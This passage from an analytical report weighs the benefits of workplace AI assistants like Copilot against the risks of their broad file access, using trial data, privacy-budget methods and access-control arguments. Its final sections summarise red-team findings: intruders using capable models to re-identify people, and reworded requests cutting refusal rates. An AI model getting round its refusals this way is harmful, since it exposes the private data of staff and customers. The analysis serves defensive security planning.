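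The department also watched 11 people do assigned tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users took about 13 minutes on average to summarise reports, compared with 42 for the others, and produced better summaries. They took longer to analyse data in Excel, about 25 minutes compared with 21, and their answers were less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result.

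The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tracked 7,137 workers through their software instead of asking them for estimates. Workers who received Copilot spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, even though many of them rarely used it. A later revision of the paper puts the saving at two hours a week among those who used it. The researchers found no change in meeting time and no clear increase in the number of documents written, which fits the Department for Business and Trade's finding that people can save time without visibly producing more.

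*NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports a larger saving of 43 minutes a day, from a pilot with 30,000 people. The rollout costs roughly £120 million, or about £238 per person. Even if that paid for only one year, saving each person three minutes per working day would cover the cost, assuming an hour of staff time is worth £25. Whether staff use the saved time for something valuable therefore matters more than whether the true saving is 16 minutes or 43.

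These totals don't show how much of the benefit depends on wide access. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, only 57 of the 1,424 recorded uses were searches for existing information. Multiplying the number of uses by the average saving for each task suggests that search accounted for about 6% of the hours saved, while meeting summaries and document drafting accounted for about half. An assistant can summarise a meeting without access to anyone else's files, so a department-only design might keep most of the benefit.

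The other trials give a less clear answer. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved the most time on searching, whereas the cross-government trial found the largest time saving in drafting. Somebody drafting a briefing may also rely on material from across the organisation, and the diaries would record that work as drafting. These results are also ageing. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), published in September, evaluates a different government assistant in a trial that ended in March 2025. Today's assistants search and analyse data far better, which probably makes wide access more valuable to both honest staff and intruders.

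A tool with one narrow job can also be useful. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in customer service on Alibaba's shopping platform. An AI assistant diagnosed each customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the employee could use, change or ignore. Employees with the assistant gave faster service and received higher ratings, though the benefits varied among them.

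### When staff turn to unapproved tools

If the approved assistant is too limited, staff may copy files into an outside chatbot that the organisation can't monitor. Tony Redmond ranks this risk above intruders questioning Copilot in *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*, published by Office 365 for IT Pros. His ranking is reasonable for many organisations, because an impatient employee can upload a file without anyone having to steal a password first.

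It is harder to say how often restrictions cause such uploads. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 41% of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. The survey shows how readily people adopt these tools, but not how many broke a rule or would have stopped if their employer had offered something better.

The decision rule can include this cost by subtracting it from the benefit. Suppose limiting the invented company to templates leads to uploads that cost it an average of £1 million a year. The templates' yearly benefit falls from £2 million to £1 million, and the department-only option is better than templates until the chance of takeover reaches about 27%, instead of 20%. Removing the assistant altogether would probably drive even more staff to outside tools, so the rule should include a cost for that option too.

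An organisation can offer much of what an outside chatbot does without letting the tool search all its files. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox* describes an internal tool that lets staff upload documents and ask questions about them. A tool that worked only on uploaded files would give an intruder much less help, because they would first have to find the right files by hand. It would still interpret any files they found as well as any other assistant with the same model.

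Confusing rules can also make an assistant less useful. Interviewees in the Department for Business and Trade pilot who were unsure of the policy often avoided Copilot more than they needed to. The Government Digital Service found that worries about security and sensitive data reduced the benefits for a minority of users. A clear list of permitted uses might restore some of the lost benefit without weakening security much.

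### Fixing privacy first or accuracy first

When an assistant answers questions about statistics, the designer also has to choose whether to fix the privacy budget first, as most systems in use do, or the accuracy of each answer. Lahjouji and Colaco describe both approaches.

Suppose an analyst has a yearly privacy budget of ε = 1 and wants 24 counts of customers. Dividing the budget equally gives each count an average error of 24. But if 20 of the counts are rough checks, for which an average error of 100 is acceptable, they use only 0.01 each, or 0.2 in total. Dividing the remaining 0.8 equally among the four important counts gives each an average error of 5, for the same total privacy loss.

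*APEx* (2017) combines the two approaches. The analyst specifies how accurate each answer must be, the system finds the way to answer with that accuracy that loses the least privacy, and the data's owner limits the total loss. The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even if each depends on earlier answers. An intruder who demanded very precise answers would therefore reach the limit sooner but could not exceed it.

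Analysts often don't know how much accuracy they need until they see a result. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) describes a way to decide in stages. The analyst uses a small part of the privacy budget to get a rough answer, then uses more to improve its accuracy only if the question seems worth it. They can repeat this until the budget runs out.

This combination of a fixed total and flexible accuracy suits a customer-data analyst because the analyst mostly studies large groups, where a little noise rarely changes a decision. The company can set the total according to how much it is willing to reveal about any one customer, and let the analyst decide how to use it.

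An incident-response desk, the team that investigates attacks on an organisation's systems, should put accuracy first. If three servers have contacted an attacker's computer, the team needs to know exactly which three, so adding noise to the answers is the wrong protection. A budget that ran out halfway through the investigation could also cause serious harm. The organisation should instead give exact answers to very few people, only during an incident, and have somebody outside the team check the log. If each of ten accounts has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that at least one is taken over is about 1%, although the loss from a single takeover could be unusually large.

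Neither method works directly for a general office assistant, because most of its answers aren't statistics. The privacy-first approach is still the better model. Hundreds or thousands of accounts can use the assistant, and few of their questions are urgent enough to justify an exception. The organisation should therefore decide what the assistant can reach before anybody asks a question, and accept that some answers will be incomplete. Staff who need more access for a particular task can request it.

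### Whether a more capable model always means more risk

Assistants become more useful as they get better at interpreting records in context, but an intruder needs the same skill. This suggests that improving this skill always increases the risk.

Several results support this. Lermen and colleagues identified far more people when they added a reasoning model to the same search, and newer Claude models did much better than older ones on the workplace situations that Li and colleagues planted. Lahjouji and Colaco add that greater autonomy makes an assistant harder to supervise, because nobody inspects each query it runs. They cite a survey finding that developers release the great majority of data agents without explicit trust or safety mechanisms.

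But a model needs much the same skill to recognise that a combination of answers would be harmful. In Patil and colleagues' tests, seeing the earlier questions helped GPT-5 block attacks but did little for two weaker models. In a more direct test by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 found a specified person's anonymous record more often than the smaller o4-mini did, but much less often than o4-mini when an instruction forbade identifying people. A more capable model is therefore not always the greater risk.

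A more capable model is safer overall only if it refuses often enough to offset its greater ability to work out secrets. Suppose a weak model can work out a secret 30% of the time and never refuses, while a strong one can work it out 90% of the time. The strong model is safer only if it refuses more than two thirds of the harmful requests. If it refuses 80%, the intruder gets the secret 18% of the time. If the intruder rewords the requests and the refusal rate drops to 50%, the intruder gets it 45% of the time. Since an intruder can choose the wording, an organisation shouldn't rely on the refusal rate it measured with its own test questions.

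Restricting the assistant's access limits the damage more reliably than refusals do. Lahjouji and Colaco call access control the primary safeguard because it limits exposure before any leak can happen. A model can't quote a travel file it can't read, but it may infer some of the file's contents from other records and general knowledge, as GPT-4 inferred a writer's city from an unusual traffic manoeuvre. An intruder can therefore learn at most what the accessible records imply, which may be much more than they state, and a more capable model gets closer to that limit.

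An organisation has reason to restrict access before it considers a weaker model. Removing an account's access to files it doesn't need protects those files whichever model an intruder uses, including the intruder's own. A weaker assistant hinders only intruders who depend on it, and it gives every honest employee worse answers.

Restricting access has little effect when the job requires all the revealing records, as in the facilities case. There the organisation has to rely on the model to recognise the harmful combination, or use templates that answer the team's routine questions without revealing who booked the room or where the finance director went.
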